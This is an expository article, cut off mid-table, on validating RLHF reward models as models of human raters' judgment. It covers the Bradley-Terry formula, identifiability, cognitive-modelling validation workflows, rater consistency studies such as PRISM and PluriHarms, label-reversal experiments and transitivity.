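# Validating reward models as models of human judgment

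## What a reward model says about the people who rated

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for the response. Developers of language models usually train it on human choices. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training adjusts the network until the responses they picked tend to score higher. The network can then score responses that nobody has read. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate answers, to filter training data and, most prominently, to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

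A reward model is trained on human choices, so it is also a model of the people who made them. Its scores for any two responses imply what share of those people would prefer one to the other. Cognitive scientists routinely fit models to human choices and have a set of tests for whether such predictions are accurate. A reward model can predict people's preferences well but work badly for training a language model, or the reverse.

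### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes RLHF as three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect preference data and fit a reward model to them. Then they let the language model write responses, score each one with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use the reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

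Raters are the people who make the choices. A preference pair is the record of one choice, consisting of a prompt, two responses and a mark on the preferred one. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that early work on language models had people choose among four responses and that later projects moved to pairs. The raters are typically many crowdworkers, whose choices the developers pool. Some preference pairs involve no rater. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2* that developers also rank responses by checking them against known answers or by asking another language model. A reward model trained only on such labels may score responses well, but it doesn't model the judgment of any raters.

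A reward model is normally an existing language model with one small layer added. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text, and the added layer reduces that list to a single score. In training, the reward model scores both responses in a pair, but the calculation uses only the difference between the two scores, called the margin.

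### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from scores to choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second, which is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, the logistic function of the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater prefers A, a margin of 1 means 73%, a margin of 2 means 88%, and a margin of about 4.6 means 99%.

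Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair the network pays a penalty, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is fair. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and here a neural network supplies the inputs.

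If a share $p$ of raters prefers A (the vote share) and the model's probability is $q$, the average of this loss over many raters is $-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$. This average is lowest when $q = p$, which matters a good deal for validation. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A, the best margin is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and a larger margin raises the loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general version. Whenever some set of scores can reproduce the true choice probabilities, minimizing the loss recovers those probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data. Otherwise, training finds the closest approximation in a specific statistical sense.

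The theorem applies in the long run, with unlimited choices, but actual preference data are far thinner. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons per model on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network extrapolates a predicted 60% from other pairs with similar text rather than from repeated votes on that pair. The loss on a single recorded choice also keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network that memorised its training pairs would drift towards certainty on all of them. This is one reason to treat the theorem as describing what training aims at, and to check separately whether training achieved it.

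### A utility with an error attached

The formula for turning rewards into probabilities follows from a simple account of how a person chooses, which economists call random utility. On a given occasion, the rater values each response at its reward plus a random error, so $U_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and $U_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B$. The rater picks A when $U_A$ is larger, or equivalently when $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + m$, where $m = r_A - r_B$ is the margin.

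To get a probability out of this, one has to assume a distribution for the errors. Take them to be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. If $\varepsilon_A$ happens to equal $x$, the chance that the rater picks A is $\exp(-e^{-(x+m)})$. Averaging over all values of $x$, and substituting $u = e^{-x}$ on the way, gives

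$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-e^{-x}(1 + e^{-m})\big)\,dx = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-m})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) contains a proof of the same result for reward models. Nothing about people singles out the Gumbel distribution. With normally distributed errors the same argument yields a different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and Sun and colleagues put the preference for the logistic version down to better empirical fit and easier mathematics. One can even do without errors: Train (2010), in *Logit*, traces the formula to Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities alone.

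A more serious question is what the error represents. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each rater is perfectly consistent, with a fixed personal bias for or against each response, and the only randomness is in which rater gets the pair. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness is instead in the comparison itself, so that the same rater might choose differently the second time. A 60% vote share could therefore come from 100 raters of whom 60 would always choose A, or from 100 identical raters who each choose A 60% of the time. The data cannot distinguish these cases if nobody judges the same pair twice, and people's ratings do shift when they repeat a judgment.

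### What the choices leave undetermined

The formula uses only the margin between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Scores of 1.4 and 1.0 give a margin of 0.4 and a 60% chance that a rater prefers the first response, and so do scores of 101.4 and 101.0. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 5 on a cooking question and 3 on a legal question do not show that raters would like the cooking answer better. *ResponseRank* (2025) discusses this point: if raters compare responses only within each domain, there is no basis for comparing scores between domains. One can compare two language models by their average scores on the same prompts, because the constants cancel, but not by their averages on two different sets of prompts. Sun and colleagues propose having raters compare responses to different prompts, which would tie the scores together,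 but this is not common practice.

A second ambiguity concerns scale and bears more directly on psychology. We can write the probability that raters choose response A over B as $\sigma(\beta(u_A - u_B))$, where $u$ is how much they value a response and $\beta$ is how consistently they act on that value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the response they value more. Raters who value A 2 units more than B but act on the difference loosely, with $\beta = 0.5$, choose A 73% of the time. So do raters who value A only half a unit more but act on the difference strictly, with $\beta = 2$. Because $\beta(u_A - u_B)$ is 1 for both groups, no number of such choices will distinguish them.

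The same thing happens over a whole data set. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and the share of choices that favor the better response depends only on the product of rater consistency and the spread of values. When both are 1, doubling either one raises that share from about 67% to about 78%. The usual remedy, as Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note on choice models, is to set the scale to 1 and estimate everything else relative to it. He warns that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it. Bradley-Terry reward models also fix the scale at 1, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this explicit by deriving them from a broader family of models.

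The ratings determine the scale of a reward model's scores, because doubling every score would change a predicted 60% chance of preferring a response to 69%. But that scale is the product of how strong the raters' preferences are and how consistently they apply them, and the ratings can't separate the two. If a reward model fitted to specialists shows larger margins than one fitted to crowdworkers, the specialists may care more about the differences, or they may just be more careful.

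### Two ways for a reward model to succeed

Most developers treat a reward model as a scoring function, which succeeds if choosing or training by its scores leads to better responses. Sun and colleagues argue that the scores only need to rank responses correctly for this purpose, because any increasing transformation of the true values leaves the same candidate ranked first. They test a simpler classifier that does not aim to estimate comparison probabilities accurately. Malik and colleagues likewise value their accuracy benchmark for how well it correlates with results in best-of-N sampling and RLHF. Lambert and colleagues chose the name "reward model" over names containing "human preferences" partly because it fits the model's use as an optimisation target "rather than an accurate representation of human values".

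The argument from order is convincing for best-of-N sampling but weaker for reinforcement learning, where the size of a score difference affects how much training changes the language model. But even if only order mattered, success in this sense would not be a fact about the raters, whose preferences stay the same whichever language model is being trained. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on that language model, and that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the language model come from different model families.

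A reward model succeeds as a model of judgment if it gives the right choice probabilities for the right people in the right situations, and all three conditions are necessary. Suppose half the raters prefer A with 90% probability and half with 30%. A prediction of 60% is correct for the pool as a whole but wrong for every rater in it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reward model as a binary logit, a standard model of individual choice, and notes that when raters differ, fitting a single one to all of them also assumes a way of combining their preferences. Situations matter because a model can match raters on short factual questions but fail on long essays or on responses from a newer language model.

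We can most easily see how the readings differ by taking one pair where 60% of raters prefer A and comparing how well three reward models predict those raters' individual choices.

| Predicted share preferring A | Margin | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 60% | 1.85 |
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 0.75 |

The models in the first two rows both score A higher, so they have the same accuracy and would lead to the same selection in best-of-N sampling. But they describe the raters very differently. One implies that 40 raters in 100 will choose B, which is what happens, and the other implies that only one will. The third model ranks A and B in the wrong order, so it fails as a scoring function on this pair, but it describes the raters much better than the model that predicts 99%. Its average loss is less than half as large because it represents the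 raters as divided.

Predictions like 99% are a practical concern. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to assess and pay raters, uses the probabilities from published reward models, including one from the Skywork series. To guard against overconfidence, it first sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each with the observed share of choices in its bin. This improved calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, on both data sets tested. Checking calibration pair by pair is harder because it requires several raters per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) aims to train automated raters to predict vote shares. It describes most existing data sets as having too few raters per pair for reliable estimates, so it uses labels generated by a language model.

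Training habits can also favour one reading over the other. Lambert reports that developers usually make a single pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that further passes can improve accuracy on their benchmark. Both could be right, because extra passes might improve the ordering of responses while inflating the margins, and accuracy would reflect only the better ordering.

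### What cognitive modelling offers

Psychologists also fit models to people's choices to learn about those people, though their models are smaller. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) sets out a workflow for determining what a researcher can learn from such a model. Its running example is a person who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%, without knowing which is which. The paper considers five models of that person. In the simplest, the person presses buttons at random. In another, the person learns the value of each machine from its payouts, and the model has two parameters, a learning rate and the consistency parameter $\beta$ from above.

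Researchers do much of the work before they collect any real data. They design an experiment in which the process of interest will show up in behaviour, and write down several models, including rivals that could plausibly be right. They then simulate each model's choices under many parameter settings to check that different models produce visibly different behaviour. Next, they test parameter recovery by simulating choices from known parameter values, fitting the model to those choices, and checking that the fitted values match the originals. When Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the learning model, recovery was fairly good overall but poorer when $\beta$ was below 1 or above 10. To test model recovery, researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each data set, and count how often the model that generated the data is selected. With noisy simulated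 players, the most complex of the five models was selected for its own data only 30% of the time.

The researcher fits the models to real choices only after this, then compares them and validates the best one by having it generate choices. Wilson and Collins insist on this last step because a model can fit better than its rivals and still be poor. In one case they cite, the point of the task was to switch options when the good one turned bad. A model that merely repeats earlier choices could not do this, yet it fitted the data better than a model that responds to rewards.

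*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth, 2019) gives a Bayesian version of these checks and adds a test of whether the model's assumptions produce plausible data before it is fitted to any. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) applies model recovery to a system that searches for cognitive models automatically. The system recovered even "alien" models that the researchers had designed to be unlike human psychology.

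Experimental design carries over in full when the model is a neural network with billions of weights, and is probably the most neglected part. Reward modellers often inherit a data set, and Wilson and Collins advise people in that position to keep thinking about which experiment would test the model. For a reward model, that experiment might have several raters per pair, or show the same pair twice. Simulation also carries over and is easy to do. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin weighted by the predicted probability.

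Parameter recovery must work differently for reward models. In the slot-machine model, the learning rate measures how far one payout shifts a person's expectations. No single weight in a reward model has such a meaning, and very different weights can produce the same scores, so there would be little point in recovering them. Researchers can instead check whether the model as a whole reproduces, for example, the choice probabilities of simulated raters, or a preference planted in those raters on purpose, such as a fixed bonus for brevity.

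Reward models can still be compared with rival models, but not by the Bayesian information criterion, the measure Wilson and Collins mostly use. It adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit. For a network with 8 billion weights trained on 77,000 preference pairs, the size of the Skywork data set in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the penalty is about 90 billion, while the misfit of a model that guesses at random is about 107,000. The network would therefore score worse than random guessing however well it fit the data. Testing on held-out data, meaning choices that the researcher keeps out of training, avoids this problem, and Wilson and Collins recommend it where such data are available. The reward model still needs serious rivals, which might include a formula that only counts words or a model with separate scores for two groups of raters.

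Validation against behaviour applies to reward models almost unchanged. The researcher uses the reward model's probabilities to simulate a crowd of raters, then checks whether it splits evenly as often as the real crowd, prefers the longer response as often, and divides over the same topics. A model that gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred in every comparison produces a nearly unanimous crowd, so its failure is obvious even if its accuracy is excellent.

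The final step in the workflow needs more caution. Once a model has passed validation, psychologists may treat its hidden quantities as estimates of something in the participant's mind, and look for matching signals in the brain or pupils. In a reward model, the hidden quantity is the score, which comes from the pooled choices of many people, each of whom may have seen a small fraction of the pairs. The score therefore summarises, at best, how a group tends to choose, and can't be read as an estimate of something in one person's mind.

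## Deciding whose judgment is modelled and whether it is stable

Before testing a reward model's predictions, a researcher has to decide which judgments the model is meant to predict. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a medical question, and 60 prefer answer A because it is clearer. But answer A gives a wrong dose, and only 30 of the same people would prefer it if they had time to look the dose up. One of the 100, a nurse, noticed the mistake and chose answer B.

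The correct prediction depends on whose judgment is modelled. A model of the nurse should predict B. A model of the vote share should give A 60%, and a model of the majority verdict should give A nearly 100%. A model of the judgment people would reach under better conditions should give A 30%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the individual choices estimates the vote share. If the developer first replaces the 100 choices with one majority label, the same model estimates the verdict instead, and its predictions will look badly overconfident when tested against individual raters.

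The targets also need different data. Estimating a vote share requires many raters per pair, since even with 25, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, has 25 quality ratings for each of 750 responses. Modelling one person requires many choices by that person, stored under an identifier. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating by its 1,500 participants to a pseudonymous code and a personal profile.

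### What counts as an error

The choice of whose judgment to model depends on why the developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under "evidence", they help the developer learn a fact, such as whether a dose is right, or the state of public opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Under "authority", their choices settle the matter because of who they are, like the votes of representatives in an assembly.

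Suppose a rater finds a joke offensive, but the developer and most other raters do not. If the raters serve as an extension of the developer's judgment, the rater has made a mistake and the developer may overrule it. If they serve as evidence about public opinion, the rater has correctly reported a minority view, and deleting the choice would bias the estimate. If they have the authority to decide, the other raters can outvote this one, but the developer should not change the rater's choice.

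The same reasoning applies to quality control. For extension, it makes sense to check raters against the developer's own labels or against each other. Agreement between raters is also a sensible check for factual questions, which have one answer to converge on, but it is a poor test of data about public opinion, because the public disagrees. Coyne considers a majority label usually sufficient for extension and factual questions but inappropriate for public opinion, where the aim is to estimate the share of people who hold each view. Under authority, majority rule is a natural default but still needs a moral argument.

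Projects differ in whose judgment they model. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT (2022) to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring raters. A reward model trained on those raters' choices is best read as an indirect model of the researchers' judgment. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne points out that OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not make clear whose standard to apply. Some raters may have given their own view while others guessed at the company's. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains why raters often agree so little, which is plausible but untested.

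### Responses with no settled preference behind them

All four targets depend on there being a judgment to model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that there is often none, especially on questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer to be cooperative. The paper sorts raters' responses into four categories.

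| Category | What lies behind the response | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demanded an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the questions; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, misuse of the scale or careless reading | Fix the task or screen raters |
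| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training |

A constructed preference can still have value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference and that training on it is defensible. The random utility account agrees. Ghafouri and colleagues object that random utility treats two other kinds of rater the same way: those with no preference at all, and those whose choices depend on something the model should not learn, such as which response appeared first.

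### Four consistency checks and what they miss

To tell these cases apart, the researchers propose checking whether people respond consistently to essentially the same question. A temporal check shows a rater the same item again later. A framing check changes the wording but not the meaning, and an order check swaps the positions of the two responses. A cross-item check tests whether a rater takes a similar position on different items about the same value. Each check detects a different kind of inconsistency. For example, a rater who always picks the response on the left will fail every order check but pass a temporal check if the order stays the same.

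For choices between two responses, the temporal score is the share of repeats on which the rater chooses the same response. A score near 50%, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a likely sign of non-attitudes, can also come from a weak preference between close responses. A rater who chooses A with 60% probability on each occasion will repeat a choice with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Low consistency is much stronger evidence of non-attitudes on pairs where one response is plainly better.

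Retests of actual preferences are rare. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored personal information, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which is what we would see if each person favoured one response with 80% probability each time. Repeat choices matched 74% of the time where the person had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same", which would presumably count as a change. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, so its 72.8% accuracy applies to strong preferences and may not carry over to close calls.

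Averages over many people can be far more stable than individual judgments. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 items that others had already rated, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the originals. With slightly different wording and another 30 people, the correlation was 0.97. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people chose between ad placements in chatbot responses, and random halves of the data gave nearly the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. A model of a population can thus have a stable target even if many of its members change their answers. But this kind of reliability does not rule out a bias that all raters share, because such a bias would appear in both halves.

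The checks also miss raters who understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three can answer consistently regardless of time, order or wording, because each has a genuine preference about a different quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

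*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) may contain an example of raters who are individually consistent but disagree with each other. Raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and scored some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Every repeat score was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For similarity of form it was 0.61. Perhaps raters had different ideas of what makes two texts the same in meaning. But one point is a generous tolerance on a five-point scale, so some of the disagreement could also come from individual raters being inconsistent.

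### Identical exchanges in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the temporal check to PRISM, whose participants chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. PRISM has no planned retest, so they searched for accidental repeats. They found 136 cases in which the same person had given scores at least 15 points apart to nearly identical exchanges. In 44 of these cases, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35.

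They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could find either balanced or evasive. In one of the measurement artifacts, the model only repeated the user's words, and the rater scored the reply 47 one time and 1 another.

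These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them because they were inconsistent, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of the reversals, not of all ratings. Their broader figures are also hard to interpret. In one table, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) are inconsistent, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs are. The larger set seems to match pairs on the prompt alone. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* had four models answer each opening prompt, so many of those pairs could be a good and a bad answer to the same question, which should get different scores.

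The researchers also used their own judgment to sort cases into the four categories. They coded each case for its type of content and for whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it, then chose a category based on these codes. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and present this as support for the taxonomy. But the result follows largely from the coding rules, under which unstable scores on generic content count as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

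Scores for the greeting may also differ because of the responses shown beside it. A person may score "Hi there!" lower beside a warmer greeting from another model than beside a dull one. Matching on prompt, response and model does not control for this.

### Reworded prompts and flipped labels in PluriHarms

For the framing check, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts, from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them equivalent in meaning. In the 281 comparisons of a rater's two scores on those three pairs, the scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate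 boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the other four pairs, where one prompt seemed clearly worse, raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 8% of comparisons.

How much this matters depends on whether the model is meant to predict individuals' judgments or the population's. On two questions about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49. The individual differences cancelled out, so a model of the population would be unaffected. On the two reactor questions, the averages were 80 and 65, so a model of the population would also have to account for the wording.

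The paired prompts may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them, so near-duplicates may be versions that were meant to differ in harm. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. One of the two software questions asks for "detailed steps" and the other specifies "without exploiting them", so a rater could reasonably score them differently.

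The paper claims that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. For both figures, the researchers measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts by theme and dividing the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in random sets of that person's ratings. This measure does not compare repeated answers to the same question.

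Raters who seem inconsistent may simply be distinguishing between prompts, as PluriHarms was designed to let people do. Suppose two raters score five prompts about fraud for harm, from a question about how scams work to a request for a phishing email. A rater who gives 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100 will tend to look consistent, while one who gives 5, 25, 50, 80 and 100 will tend to look inconsistent. The second rater's average is also lower, at 52 against 92. Differences like these could explain why the supposedly less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, even if everyone's preferences were perfectly stable.

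The 13-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points. For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flips about 11% of labels. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so some labels would flip after any change of raters, and dropping a random half would show how many.

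### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation for unstable ratings is that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items, and that it varies with wording and content. The first point is somewhat persuasive for PluriHarms, which excludes eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. But a person can pass all three checks and still skim some of the 150 prompts. The link with content is weaker evidence because in PRISM it comes largely from the coding rules. Inattention could well explain the "Hello" scores.

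Another objection is that ratings are unstable, but existing statistical tools can deal with this. For example, a model can give each rater a separate consistency parameter $\beta$ and include effects for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four kinds of response need different treatment, and that a single noise distribution would not distinguish them. They add that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments, while standard noise has no direction. This second argument is unconvincing because it relies on the within-theme measure.

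The argument that non-attitudes need different treatment is better, but it is as much about data as about models. A richer model can represent a rater with non-attitudes on every item by setting $\beta = 0$. Such a rater is hard to identify, though, because someone with firm preferences who sees evenly matched responses also makes choices that look nearly random. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs other people's choices on the same pairs, or the same person's choices on repeated pairs and pairs with an obvious answer. Preference data sets often have neither.

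### Choice blindness and reversed labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is misreported to them. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic data set. On four of these trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them why they chose it. People objected on only 18 of these 200 altered trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness", and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

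The result does not show that the original choices were wrong or unstable. The swap came after the choice, so an ordinary project would already have recorded the participant's actual choice. Participants could also no longer see the two responses side by side. On 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reasons they gave fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they had kept some of their original preference. On 21% the reasons fitted the swapped response, and on 35.5% they were too vague to tell. The experiment gives good reason not to use raters' explanations to verify their choices. A retest would be needed to show whether raters would choose the same way again, and Wu leaves that to future work.

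In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 preference pairs after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average margin shrank much faster, halving at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

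The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. If raters prefer A with probability $p$ and someone reverses a share $s$ of the labels, the data will favour A with probability

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 0.3$, A wins with probability 0.62. A model can therefore still rank the pair correctly, but the margin that best fits the data falls from 1.39 to 0.49. This smaller margin is accurate if the target is the labels, including the reversed ones, but it is an error if the target is the raters' judgment, because it understates their preference for A.

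Reversing labels is also a harsher test than unstable judgment, because a rater who answers at random still gives the original label half the time. Reversing 16% of labels therefore corresponds to making about a third of choices at random. Wu also reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu takes this as a warning because preferences are easiest to influence in close pairs, but this test is also too harsh, since unsure raters would not reverse every close pair.

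In best-of-N sampling, a reward model trained with half its labels reversed selected responses that were no better than random picks when scored by the model trained on clean labels. The scores it gave its own selections still kept rising as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scores, because adding candidates can't lower the maximum, so a rising score is no evidence that the model still reflects what people prefer.

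### A minimum data design

Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference data sets lack the repeated and reworded items that their checks need. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. Adding repeated and reworded items is fairly cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

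| Element | What it makes visible |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous code for each rater | Whether one person changed their mind or two people disagreed |
| Repeated pairs in the same order | How often people change their choice with nothing else changed |
| Repeated pairs in swapped order | How far position affects the choice |
| Reworded items | How far wording affects the choice |

Repeats in the same order should be separate from repeats in swapped order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order on its repeats, which was harmless because the ratings hardly changed. Otherwise, it would have been impossible to tell whether time or position was responsible. If raters repeat 75% of their choices in the same order and 65% in swapped order, the 10-point difference is an estimate of the effect of position.

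Rewording the question given to raters takes care because it can change the criterion. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" have the same meaning, but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a second criterion. A few pairs in which one response is obviously better or both are identical are also useful for checking raters. A rater who strongly prefers one of two identical responses is either not reading them or choosing by position.

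With 200 raters and eight repeats of each kind per person, a researcher has 1,600 repeated choices of each kind, enough to estimate the overall rate at which raters repeat their choices to within two or three percentage points. Eight repeats are too few to learn much about any one person. Even the 15 to 20 that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for scoring individual raters leave a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is weak grounds for excluding someone.

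The rest of the study design depends on which judgment the reward model is meant to predict. To model the share of people who prefer each response, the researcher needs many raters on at least some of the pairs. To model what people would choose under better conditions, the researcher can have the same raters judge some pairs again with more time and a way to check facts. If they change their minds, the researcher should model the second choice.

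## Checking whether a single score can represent the judgments

Even if every rater is attentive and has a settled preference on every pair, there may be no set of scores that reproduces their pooled choices. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own vote share, but a Bradley-Terry model has only nine independent score differences to match them. If no set of scores fits all 45 vote shares, more data and longer training will not remove the mismatch.

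### What a single score rules out

Score margins add up, so if response A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. A Bradley-Terry model that gives A a 73% chance against B, and B a 73% chance against C, must therefore give A an 88% chance against C. If the real vote share for A over C is 75%, no set of scores will fit all three pairs.

Statisticians often test looser conditions that don't depend on the exact formula. Let $p_{AB}$ be the vote share for A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, for any three responses,

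$$p_{AB} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ and } \ p_{BC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \Rightarrow \ p_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Strong stochastic transitivity requires more of the third pair:

$$p_{AB} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ and } \ p_{BC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \Rightarrow \ p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

The weak condition means that majority preferences form a ranking. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) explains that this condition holds exactly when some score agrees with the majority on every pair. The strong condition holds for every model in which a larger score difference means a higher probability of being preferred, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model. Vote shares of 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 65% for A over C meet the weak condition but not the strong one. A score could still rank these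 responses as the majority does, but no such model could reproduce the vote shares from the score differences.

### Three consistent groups that form a cycle

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A-B-C, a third rank them B-C-A, and a third rank them C-A-B.

| Pair | A-B-C raters | B-C-A raters | C-A-B raters | Vote share | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | 67% for A | 50% |
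| B or C | B | B | C | 67% for B | 50% |
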